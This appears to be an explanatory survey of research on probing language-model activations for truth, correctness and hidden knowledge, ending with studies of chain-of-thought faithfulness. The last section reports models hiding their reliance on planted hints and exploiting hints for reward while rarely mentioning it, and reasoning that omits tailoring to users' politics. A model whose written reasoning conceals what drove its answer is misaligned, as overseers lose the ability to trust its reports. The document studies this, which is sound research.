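Word counts miss much of what a text conveys, so a better test is whether a different language model, given the same text, would supply the same information. Sometimes it does. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects unsupported claims in a response from the activations of a second model as it reads that response, without access to the model that wrote it. Its probe reached an AUC of 0.894 overall and 0.881 among responses of similar length.

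In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's activations do. They marked answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B as correct or incorrect, then trained probes to predict, from activations at the end of the question, whether a given model would answer correctly. One probe used that model's own activations. Others used a different model's activations for the same question but were trained on the same labels. The *premium gap* is the AUC of the model's own probe minus the AUC of the best probe on another model. A positive gap would suggest what they call privileged knowledge, information about a model's success that an outside observer can't get from the question.

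Across all the questions, Ashuach and colleagues found no consistent gap. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe on Gemma's activations can predict Llama's success well by predicting Gemma's. To remove this shortcut, they tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on the disagreements could learn to predict Gemma's success and give the opposite answer for Llama.

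On three sets of factual questions, a gap then appeared for all three models, and it was statistically significant in all nine cases. On two sets of mathematical questions, it did not. A later run added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, both as a model to predict and as a rival source of activations. Its results for one factual set, TriviaQA, and one mathematical set, MATH, were as follows:

| Model whose success the probes predict | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
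|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

These gaps are averages over layers. The factual gap is close to zero in the early layers and starts to grow at about layer 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues think the gap reflects whether each model retrieves the fact. Mathematical difficulty seems to depend more on the problem than on the model, so a probe can read it equally well from another model's activations.

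The factual advantage is real but small. Ashuach and colleagues also report what share of the distance to a perfect score each gap covers. For Gemma on TriviaQA, this share implies an AUC of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 for the best rival. On the questions where the models differ, Gemma's activations therefore predict its success only slightly better than chance. The gap may also come partly from how the researchers chose the questions. If a probe on another model has learned to rely on that model's own chance of success, that signal will be misleading on every question where the two models differ.

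Much of the signal on ordinary questions comes from their subject matter. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses …", and trained probes on the resulting activations. On the factual sets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they did no better than chance, since the nouns in such problems reveal little about their difficulty.

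### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can also find information that has no effect on the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. *Ablation* removes the probe's direction, and *steering* pushes the activation along it:

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

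Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push.

The clearest tests involve tasks with strict rules. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe can reconstruct the board from the model's activations. Researchers can then edit an activation so that the probe reads one square differently, without changing the list of moves. The paper argues that if the model then predicts moves that are legal on the edited board, this is strong evidence that it computes its moves from an internal version of the board.

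Truth probes have given more mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found general directions, which separate true from false in many kinds of statement, and narrow ones, which work for only one kind. Steering along the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along a general direction made its performance slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the general direction when it answers, even though its activations encode it.

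A failed ablation is hard to interpret, because activations often hold the same information in several directions. Ying and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. The first five directions all worked well across every kind of statement, so removing one would leave the model four others to use. Steering can mislead in the opposite way, since a large push may produce activations that never occur in normal use. Comparing its effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction helps to rule this out.

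### What it takes to call it a belief

A property that affects the output may still not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for counting it as one, which a model can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means that the decoded values are mostly right on facts the model should have learned, because true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. *Coherence* means that the values are consistent with each other. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 90%, it should give the negation about 10% and a paraphrase about 90%. *Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects. *Use* means that the model relies on the property as a belief when producing its output.

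Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can only train it on settled facts. On those facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Researchers can also test whether the probe's probabilities are coherent, even when they don't know the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should still add up to 1. However, what most Westerners believe can also be fairly coherent, so a probe that tracks those beliefs might pass this test too.

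Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly for practical reasons. If a model kept track of truth differently in each subject, a probe trained on geography would not reveal what the model believes about medicine. Use is the hardest criterion to test, because nobody has a full account of how a model gets from its beliefs to its words. For example, true beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform or to deceive, but it would write different things in each case.

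### Truth or familiarity

Several studies suggest that truth probes partly track how familiar a statement is. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated factual errors based on a strong association from those that aren't. If a model outputs that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error comes from a strong association between the two names. If it gives a wrong birthplace for someone it has no information about, there is no such association. They sorted the errors by blocking the model's attention to the person's name and measuring how much its predictions changed.

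On Llama 3 8B, probes separated correct answers from errors that did not come from an association with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. For errors that came from a strong association, the AUCs were only 0.58 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether it is right. The way they sorted the errors contributes to this contrast, because correct answers also tend to depend heavily on the subject's name. Still, the results show that probes are least reliable on errors that come from a strong association. These errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

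Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the results don't depend on whether a probe trained on the original wording generalises to the altered wording. On simple statements, the probes' AUC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. On a set of exam questions, it fell even for those the model had answered correctly. Some of the decline may come from the model failing to parse garbled sentences rather than failing to represent whether they are true.

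In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained probes after relabelling as true some statements that are neither true nor false. Some of these statements came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others used invented names. Across 21 models, true statements generally lost their "true" label more often when the relabelled statements used invented names than when they came from fiction, although the effect was clearer when the researchers questioned the models directly.

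Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because probes also work on statements the model is unlikely to have read. Poulis and colleagues separated correct from incorrect equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", though this worked only in later layers than it did for simple facts. Ying and colleagues trained each probe on one of five kinds of truth, including logical inferences, definitions and facts about fictional worlds, and each worked well on the other four.

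The same probes did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on these lies too, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect them.

Training a probe only on honest answers causes a related problem. The correct answer is then always the one the model is about to give, so the probe could learn to track either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes in a game where the model sometimes has to deceive. They still identified the correct answer in the middle layers, but their readings reversed in later layers. A researcher who looked only at the later layers might conclude that the model no longer represented the correct answer. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive answers, and varying which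 symbol stands for the correct answer so that the probe can't simply read the symbol.

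## Facts a model can rank correctly but does not state

A probe may pick out the true answer to a question that the model gets wrong. This doesn't show that the information is missing from the model's output, because the model may also give the true answer a fairly high probability, and anyone who can read its logits could then find it without the probe. Researchers therefore compare probes with scores computed from output probabilities. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score computed from its activations identifies true answers better than any score computed from its output probabilities.

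### Choosing among sampled answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, provided early evidence. They sampled 30 answers to each question from Mistral 7B Instruct and used a probe to choose the one it rated most likely to be correct. The probe read the activation at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". This raised accuracy on trivia, on mathematics and on pronoun questions designed to expose gender bias. The gain was small where the model was usually right, but reached 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model was usually wrong or had no preference for the right answer.

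Orgad and colleagues compared the probe's choices in this test with the model's default answer, a random choice and a majority vote, so the test doesn't show whether a score based on probabilities would have chosen just as well. They did compare the probe with logits in a separate test of error detection. On trivia questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, while the best logit-based score had 0.75 and 0.79. But when they tested each probe on a task it had not trained on, it rarely did better than the logits. They concluded that earlier evidence for a general truth signal may have been overstated.

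### Knowledge as correct ranking

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this kind of comparison by defining a model as knowing a fact to the extent that it scores correct answers above wrong ones. A single answer is a poor test because it depends on random sampling and on how the question is worded. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should also score both "NYC" and "New York City" above wrong answers.

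For a question $q$, let $C$ be the set of correct answers in all their wordings, $W$ the set of plausible wrong answers, and $S$ any function that uses the model to score an answer. $K$ is the share of correct-wrong pairs that the score puts in the right order:

$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{c \in C}\,\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,c) > S(q,w)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. A random ranking gives a $K$ of 0.5 on average. $K$ is like an AUC calculated separately for each question, so separating easy questions from hard ones does not raise it.

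Gekhman and colleagues tested three *external* scores, which use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. For the third, *P(True)*, they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability of the label for "correct". Their *internal* score comes from a linear probe on an activation recorded after the model has read the question and the answer.

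As an illustration, take the capital of Australia with one correct answer, four wrong ones and these invented scores:

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Melbourne | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Brisbane | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Each of the four pairs matches Canberra with another city. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks Canberra above Brisbane and Perth but below Sydney and Melbourne, so $K = 2/4 = 0.5$. P(True) ranks it below only Sydney, so $K = 3/4 = 0.75$. The probe ranks it first, so $K = 4/4 = 1$. The probe's score is 0.25 higher than the best external score, or 33% higher in relative terms. At a temperature of one, this model would still answer "Sydney" more than half the time.

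*Inside-Out* defines a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score has a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

### What *Inside-Out* found

Gekhman and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. Each has a single answer that is hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question at a temperature of one. For 64% of questions, the true answer never came up, so they added it by hand. A fourth model judged which answers were correct, and it was more than 99% accurate in a manual check of 1,080 verdicts.

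The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model could answer, with the model's correct answer to each paired with a wrong one. Training on many questions that the model couldn't answer might have taught the probe to detect whether the model knew the subject, which would not help it rank several answers to the same question.

The probe had a higher average $K$ than any external score for every model and question type. It beat the best external score by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% on average. These are relative differences, so a 40% gap could mean a $K$ of 0.7 against 0.5. In a smaller test of Qwen 3 32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%.

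P(True) was the best external score in every case, so these models recognise right answers better than they produce them. The way the researchers collected candidate answers also puts scores based on the probability of writing an answer at a disadvantage. Wrong answers enter the set because the model is fairly likely to write them, while the researchers add the true answer by hand when the model is unlikely to write it. P(True) doesn't have this disadvantage, so it is the more informative comparison for the probe.

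Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" both counted as correct, and the other four candidates were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. $K$ was 3/8 by the probability of writing the answer, 2/8 after adjusting for length, 5/8 by P(True) and 8/8 by the probe. The probe's scores were only 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo". With a cutoff of 0.5 it would have rejected all six candidates, but $K$ depends only on their order.

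For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. In 9% of all questions, the model never wrote the true answer, but the probe scored it above every wrong one. This falls to 7.2% if we count only the questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that a model knows perfectly but practically never generates. "Perfectly" means only that the true answer outscored every wrong answer in the sample, which is stronger evidence when there are more wrong answers. A random ranking would put the true answer ahead of four wrong ones 20% of the time, but ahead of 99 wrong ones only 1% of the time. The probe also has an advantage over the model when it answers, because the probe uses activations from a run in which the name was already supplied, much as people can recognise a name that they could not recall.

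Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 samples raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the answer the model was most likely to write gave 22.3%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, and the probe chose correctly for just over half of those. Adding the true answers to the samples by hand raised its accuracy to 32.0%, so much of the possible improvement depends on answers that sampling almost never produces.

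A high $K$ doesn't guarantee that the top answer is right. Suppose two scores rank the same five answers, two correct and three wrong. From best to worst, the first score's ranking is correct, wrong, wrong, wrong, correct, and the second's is wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong. The first score has the lower $K$ (3/6 against 4/6), but only the first puts a correct answer on top.

Larger models may have a similar problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models encode nearly all the facts in its benchmark but still often fail to recall them. When the models were allowed to think before answering, they recalled a substantial share of the facts they had otherwise missed.

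### Right answers among the likeliest tokens

Sometimes a model gives the right answer a high logit but outputs a different token. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State while assigning Olympia a high probability. The paper's measure, *Hits@k*, is the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the $k$ tokens with the highest logits. For Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions, Hits@k was 17.2% with $k = 1$. With $k = 100$ it was between 87% and 91%, depending on how well known the subjects were.

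These figures are hard to interpret because the rule for a match is so loose. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "the" would count as a hit for "Athens". Some of the 100 tokens will match by luck, and Tao and colleagues don't report the hit rate expected by chance. For $k = 5$, the paper gives 57.9% in the text but at most 48.3% in the detailed results. Even with a strict rule, a model that knew only the names of some cities in Washington could have Olympia among its top 100 tokens. Unlike $K$, Hits@k doesn't require the right answer to rank above any particular wrong one.

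In a second experiment by Tao and colleagues, the option to answer "unsure" suppressed some correct answers, but far fewer than the Hits@k scores suggest. The researchers removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most likely remaining token, and let the model continue from there. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of correct answers about the best-known subjects from 9.8% to 13.6%. The largest gain among nine models was for Llama 3 70B, from 11.2% to 23.0%.

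### A misplaced threshold

For yes/no questions, a model's logits may contain the right information while the model applies the wrong cutoff to them. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case in Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. They gave it premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each invalid one differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, had an AUC of 0.964.

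Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin between the two logits:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

If the only choices are YES and NO, the model answers YES whenever the margin $m$ is above zero. The margin had an AUC of 0.887, so valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones. But all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. For example, if valid conclusions have margins of around 9 and invalid ones around 7, a cutoff of zero gives YES for all of them, while a cutoff of 8 separates them.

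A better cutoff recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising it from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues fitted the cutoff on 29 of their 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Using the median margin as the cutoff worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, raising accuracy to 82%. The examples moved the average margin to almost exactly zero but changed the ranking much less.

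The probe's advantage over the margin was much smaller in larger models of the same family:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

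Written accuracy drops at 8B for a different reason, which is that 113 of that model's 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt and the answer labels. Across 90 variants on five models, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the AUC of the margin changed much less. They conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

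That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The logic task is artificial, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. In a second task, Qwen 3 0.6B read a list of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position. For routes of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's advantage of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, and no cutoff on the margin can separate true claims from false ones well. For routes of four to six moves, both scores were close to chance (0.538 and 0.581), so there was little for a probe to find. Activations may therefore add the most information when a model has only partly solved a problem.

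Changing the cutoff would not fix some other failures either. When the answer labels were arbitrary letters instead of words, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, apparently because it had mixed up which letter meant what.

The probe's high AUC on the logic task comes partly from many invalid conclusions sounding less plausible even without the premises. A probe on activations from runs that left out the premises still reached an AUC of 0.817. When a false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

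### How much of *Inside-Out* this explains

A misplaced cutoff can't have produced the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ does not use one. Subtracting 0.3 from every P(True) score in the Canberra example leaves the order of the cities unchanged, so $K$ stays at 0.75. P(True) is in fact a margin in another form. Gekhman and colleagues calculated it from the logits of two labels, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect":

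$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

This score rises whenever the margin $z_A - z_B$ rises, so the two rank answers identically. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore already compared their probe with the kind of score that Villuri and colleagues say a probe has to beat, and the probe did better in all 12 combinations of model and question type.

A bias that varies between answers is more serious, because it can change how the answers rank. Suppose a model tends to call any well-known company correct. P(True) would then be higher for BMW than for Volvo Buses on almost any question about vehicles. Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing probes with scores corrected for such preferences, but none of the external scores in *Inside-Out* has this correction. One could estimate the bias by pairing each answer with many unrelated questions and averaging the margins.

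The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 labelled pairs of answers, while the three external scores had no training. A fairer comparison would be with a small classifier trained on the same pairs to combine all three external scores. By definition, hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and testing three cannot establish that. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better internal score might reveal more knowledge. But a better external score would shrink the gap, so the result could also be an overestimate.

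Villuri and colleagues also object that probes may rely on cues in the wording of answers. They had models write conclusions instead of judging them. A classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe, because the models' wrong answers were often fragments. This is less of a problem for *Inside-Out*, because its answers are nearly all short names. Text classifiers trained on the same pairs as the probe were right 49% to 51% of the time on a balanced test, compared with 64% for the probe.

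Those classifiers used only word counts or averaged word vectors, so they could capture little about who makes buses. A separate language model given the same text might do better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also ranks right and wrong answers to the same question. In one set of answers, an older language model given only the text had an AUC of 0.719, close to the probe's 0.740. That comparison used 73 pairs, and in another set the probe seemed to do better than the language model.

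The gap in *Inside-Out* is therefore not a threshold error, although stronger external scores might well reduce it. Villuri and colleagues found a very small advantage at 8B, but this result may not carry over to facts. In their task, the prompt contains everything needed to judge a conclusion, whereas the model has to retrieve a fact such as the manufacturer of the Volvo B58 from its weights.

### Losses at the decision and losses before it

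Training classifiers on the output scores as well as on the activations makes the comparison fairer. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, did this with five language models that accept audio. They tested each model on two collections of recordings, CREMA-D and VESUS, asking whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral.

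Peng and Nuchged measured four accuracies at the token where the model gives its answer:

- $A_{\text{gen}}$ is the accuracy of the answer that the model writes.
- $A_{\text{opt}}$ is the accuracy of the option with the highest logit.
- $A_{\text{aff}}$ is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the differences between the four options' logits.
- $A_{\text{state}}$ is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the whole activation that produces those logits.

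The distance from the written answer to the activation then splits into three parts:

$$A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{gen}} = (A_{\text{opt}} - A_{\text{gen}}) + (A_{\text{aff}} - A_{\text{opt}}) + (A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{aff}})$$

The $A_{\text{opt}} - A_{\text{gen}}$ part of the gap was practically zero throughout, because the models wrote the option with the highest logit. $A_{\text{aff}} - A_{\text{opt}}$ is the *decision-rule gap*, the accuracy a better rule could gain from the same logits. $A_{\text{state}} - A_{\text{aff}}$ is the *readout-coverage gap*, the additional accuracy a classifier gains from the whole activation.

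On average, the written answers were right 47.4% of the time and the classifier on the activations 75.2%. Of the 27.8 points between them, about 9.7 came from the decision rule and 18.1 from readout coverage. The decision-rule gap was the larger of the two in four of the ten combinations. The results for four models on CREMA-D show how much the balance can vary:

| Model | Written answer | Decision-rule gap | Readout-coverage gap | Classifier on the activation |
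|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 19.7 | 6.0 | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 20.7 | 13.8 | 87.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.9% | 18.6 | 27.2 | 85.7% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 7.5 | 36.8 | 72.2% |

Part of a decision-rule gap is easy to fix. Peng and Nuchged averaged each model's option probabilities over many recordings to measure its bias toward each option, then shifted the logits to cancel that bias. For a yes/no question, this means moving the cutoff. The method needs no labels, but it assumes that the four emotions are about equally common. It improved the written answers in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 points, and closed 27% to 87% of the decision-rule gap.

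Changing the rule applied to the option logits cannot close a readout-coverage gap. Four logits have only three independent differences, so the choice between the options depends on only three directions in an activation with thousands of entries. A model can represent emotion along other directions without affecting which option wins. For Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, a classifier limited to the three directions that determine the choice was right 34.2% of the time on new speakers, while one limited to three directions outside them was right 66.8% of the time. Peng and Nuchged used the emotion labels to select the outside directions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 66.8% result still shows that the outside directions hold information about emotion that generalizes to new speakers.

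To test whether the models used this information, Peng and Nuchged paired recordings of one speaker saying the same sentence with different emotions. They then copied part of the activation from one recording's run into the other's. Copying four selected directions that do not feed the option logits changed the answer at most 2.1 percentage points more often than copying random directions. Copying the directions that feed the option logits changed it 1.8 to 36.3 points more often. The models therefore made little use of the extra information when they answered, even though a classifier could read it. Information spread over more than four directions could have a larger effect.

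A readout-coverage gap may not be hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it, because a model produces many scores besides the four option logits. The logit for a word such as "furious" might carry some of the information that those four miss, and a score based on that logit would count as external.

The small Qwen model that always answers YES has mainly a decision-rule gap. A fixed preference for one label can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, but without a classifier trained on the external scores, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from readout coverage.

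### Grammar judged by probability and by question

Chen and Jumelet measured grammar accuracy in 101 languages in two ways. They checked whether a model gives the correct sentence in a pair a higher probability, and they asked it which sentence is correct, 1 or 2. The *inarticulate gap* is the first accuracy minus the second. One English pair is "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". The probability score is $K$ with a single pair, so it needs no cutoff.

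For the largest instruction-trained model in each family, the results were as follows:

| Model | By probability | When asked | Inarticulate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

Gemma 4's gap turned negative because instruction training made its probabilities a worse guide to grammar. Before that training, it scored 85.6% by probability and 84.4% when asked. Training lowered the probability score by 9.5 points and the score when asked by only 2.1.

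A small gap can also mean that the model has little knowledge to express. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the gap for Gemma 3 shrank from 22.8 points in the 1B model to 3.8 in the 27B model. In the 36 languages with the least text, the gap was small at both sizes (3.5 and 4.7 points), but the 27B model scored only 61.7% when measured by probability, where guessing gives 50%. Probabilities can also understate what a model knows. Adding a short introduction in the language being tested, such as "This is a sentence in German" written in German, raised the probability-based scores, mostly for languages with little text.

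Some of the gap between what a model ranks correctly and what it states may be a threshold error. The grammatical sentence comes first in about half the questions, so a model that nearly always answered "1" would score close to 50% however well its logits ranked the sentences. Llama 3 scored 57.3%, but its logits may rank the sentences better than that. Comparing its logits for "1" and "2", after correcting for any general preference between them, would test this. *Inside-Out* asked the model whether an answer was correct and used P(True), which keeps the full margin instead of just the chosen label. This worked better than using the probability of writing the answer.

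Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may cause hidden knowledge by concentrating probability on a single answer. The other two gaps seem to start before that training. Chen and Jumelet found an inarticulate gap in models without instruction training, and the size of a language's gap in those models predicted its size after instruction training, with a correlation of 0.60. Villuri and colleagues found the bias towards YES in the untuned version of Qwen 3 0.6B, where the average margin was already 2.6 standard deviations above zero, but the untuned 4B model had almost no bias and judged 91.4% of the conclusions correctly.

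## Written reasoning that omits or contradicts what the activations show

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes in thousands of words. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. It gives a model far more room than a one-word answer, and developers read it to check why a model did something.

A model's written reasoning can mislead readers in three ways. It may leave out something that caused the answer, misdescribe how the model reached it, or state something that the activations contradict. Researchers can show an omission without looking inside the model, by adding a possible cause to the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. Showing a misdescription requires some knowledge of the model's computation, and showing a contradiction requires a reliable reading of what the model represents as true.

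### Causes the text leaves out

The standard test for omissions is to plant a hint in a question. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions.

Each model first answered a question without a hint, then answered it again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others placed it in the question's metadata, in an automated grader's key or in a stolen answer key, or moved it to the top of the list. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the answer as influenced. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying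 on the hint. The *faithfulness rate* is

$$\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The models Young tested acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it influenced, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

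The rate depends heavily on the details of the test. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, it was 39% in the original study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in an earlier test by Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, where a DeepSeek model without reasoning training scored 7%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the model itself may have changed in the meantime. Young also classified the same answers a second way, using keyword rules and then a panel of three models for the unclear cases:

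| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword rules and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader's key | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Any mention of the professor's view was enough to satisfy the keyword rules, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that view. A model can mention the professor and then give a different argument for the same option. Some answers may also have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint, because Young ran each question only once per condition and almost any change to a prompt can change a borderline answer.

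People who see only the final answer are less likely to learn that a hint influenced it. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of these cases, and the final answer did in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing the acknowledgement, but it could also be brevity, since answers to exam questions rarely include sources.

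AI agents also pick up cues from emails, files and web pages that they read through software tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether models state that they are tailoring an answer to a user's preferences. In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county board's vote on resettling refugees and has information about the user's politics. This information appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the preference.

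Gema and colleagues measure how often a model's answer follows the preference but its reasoning doesn't state a decision to do so. If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 40% of those cases, the unstated share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce the difference in unstated answers.

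Part of the unstated share is probably coincidence. Each scenario appears with each of two opposite preferences, so a model that ignored the preference would still match it half the time. Across the models, 43% to 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues exclude cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, but some chance matches remain. If cues from tools influence answers less, a larger share of the matches in that condition will be coincidental, and there will be fewer decisions influenced by the cue for the reasoning to state.

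Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission doesn't make reasoning unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many activations, and putting it into sentences loses information, so the text can be accurate but incomplete. If this loss explains the omissions, they argue, some responses should mention the hint even when others leave it out. They therefore sampled many responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ would mention it.

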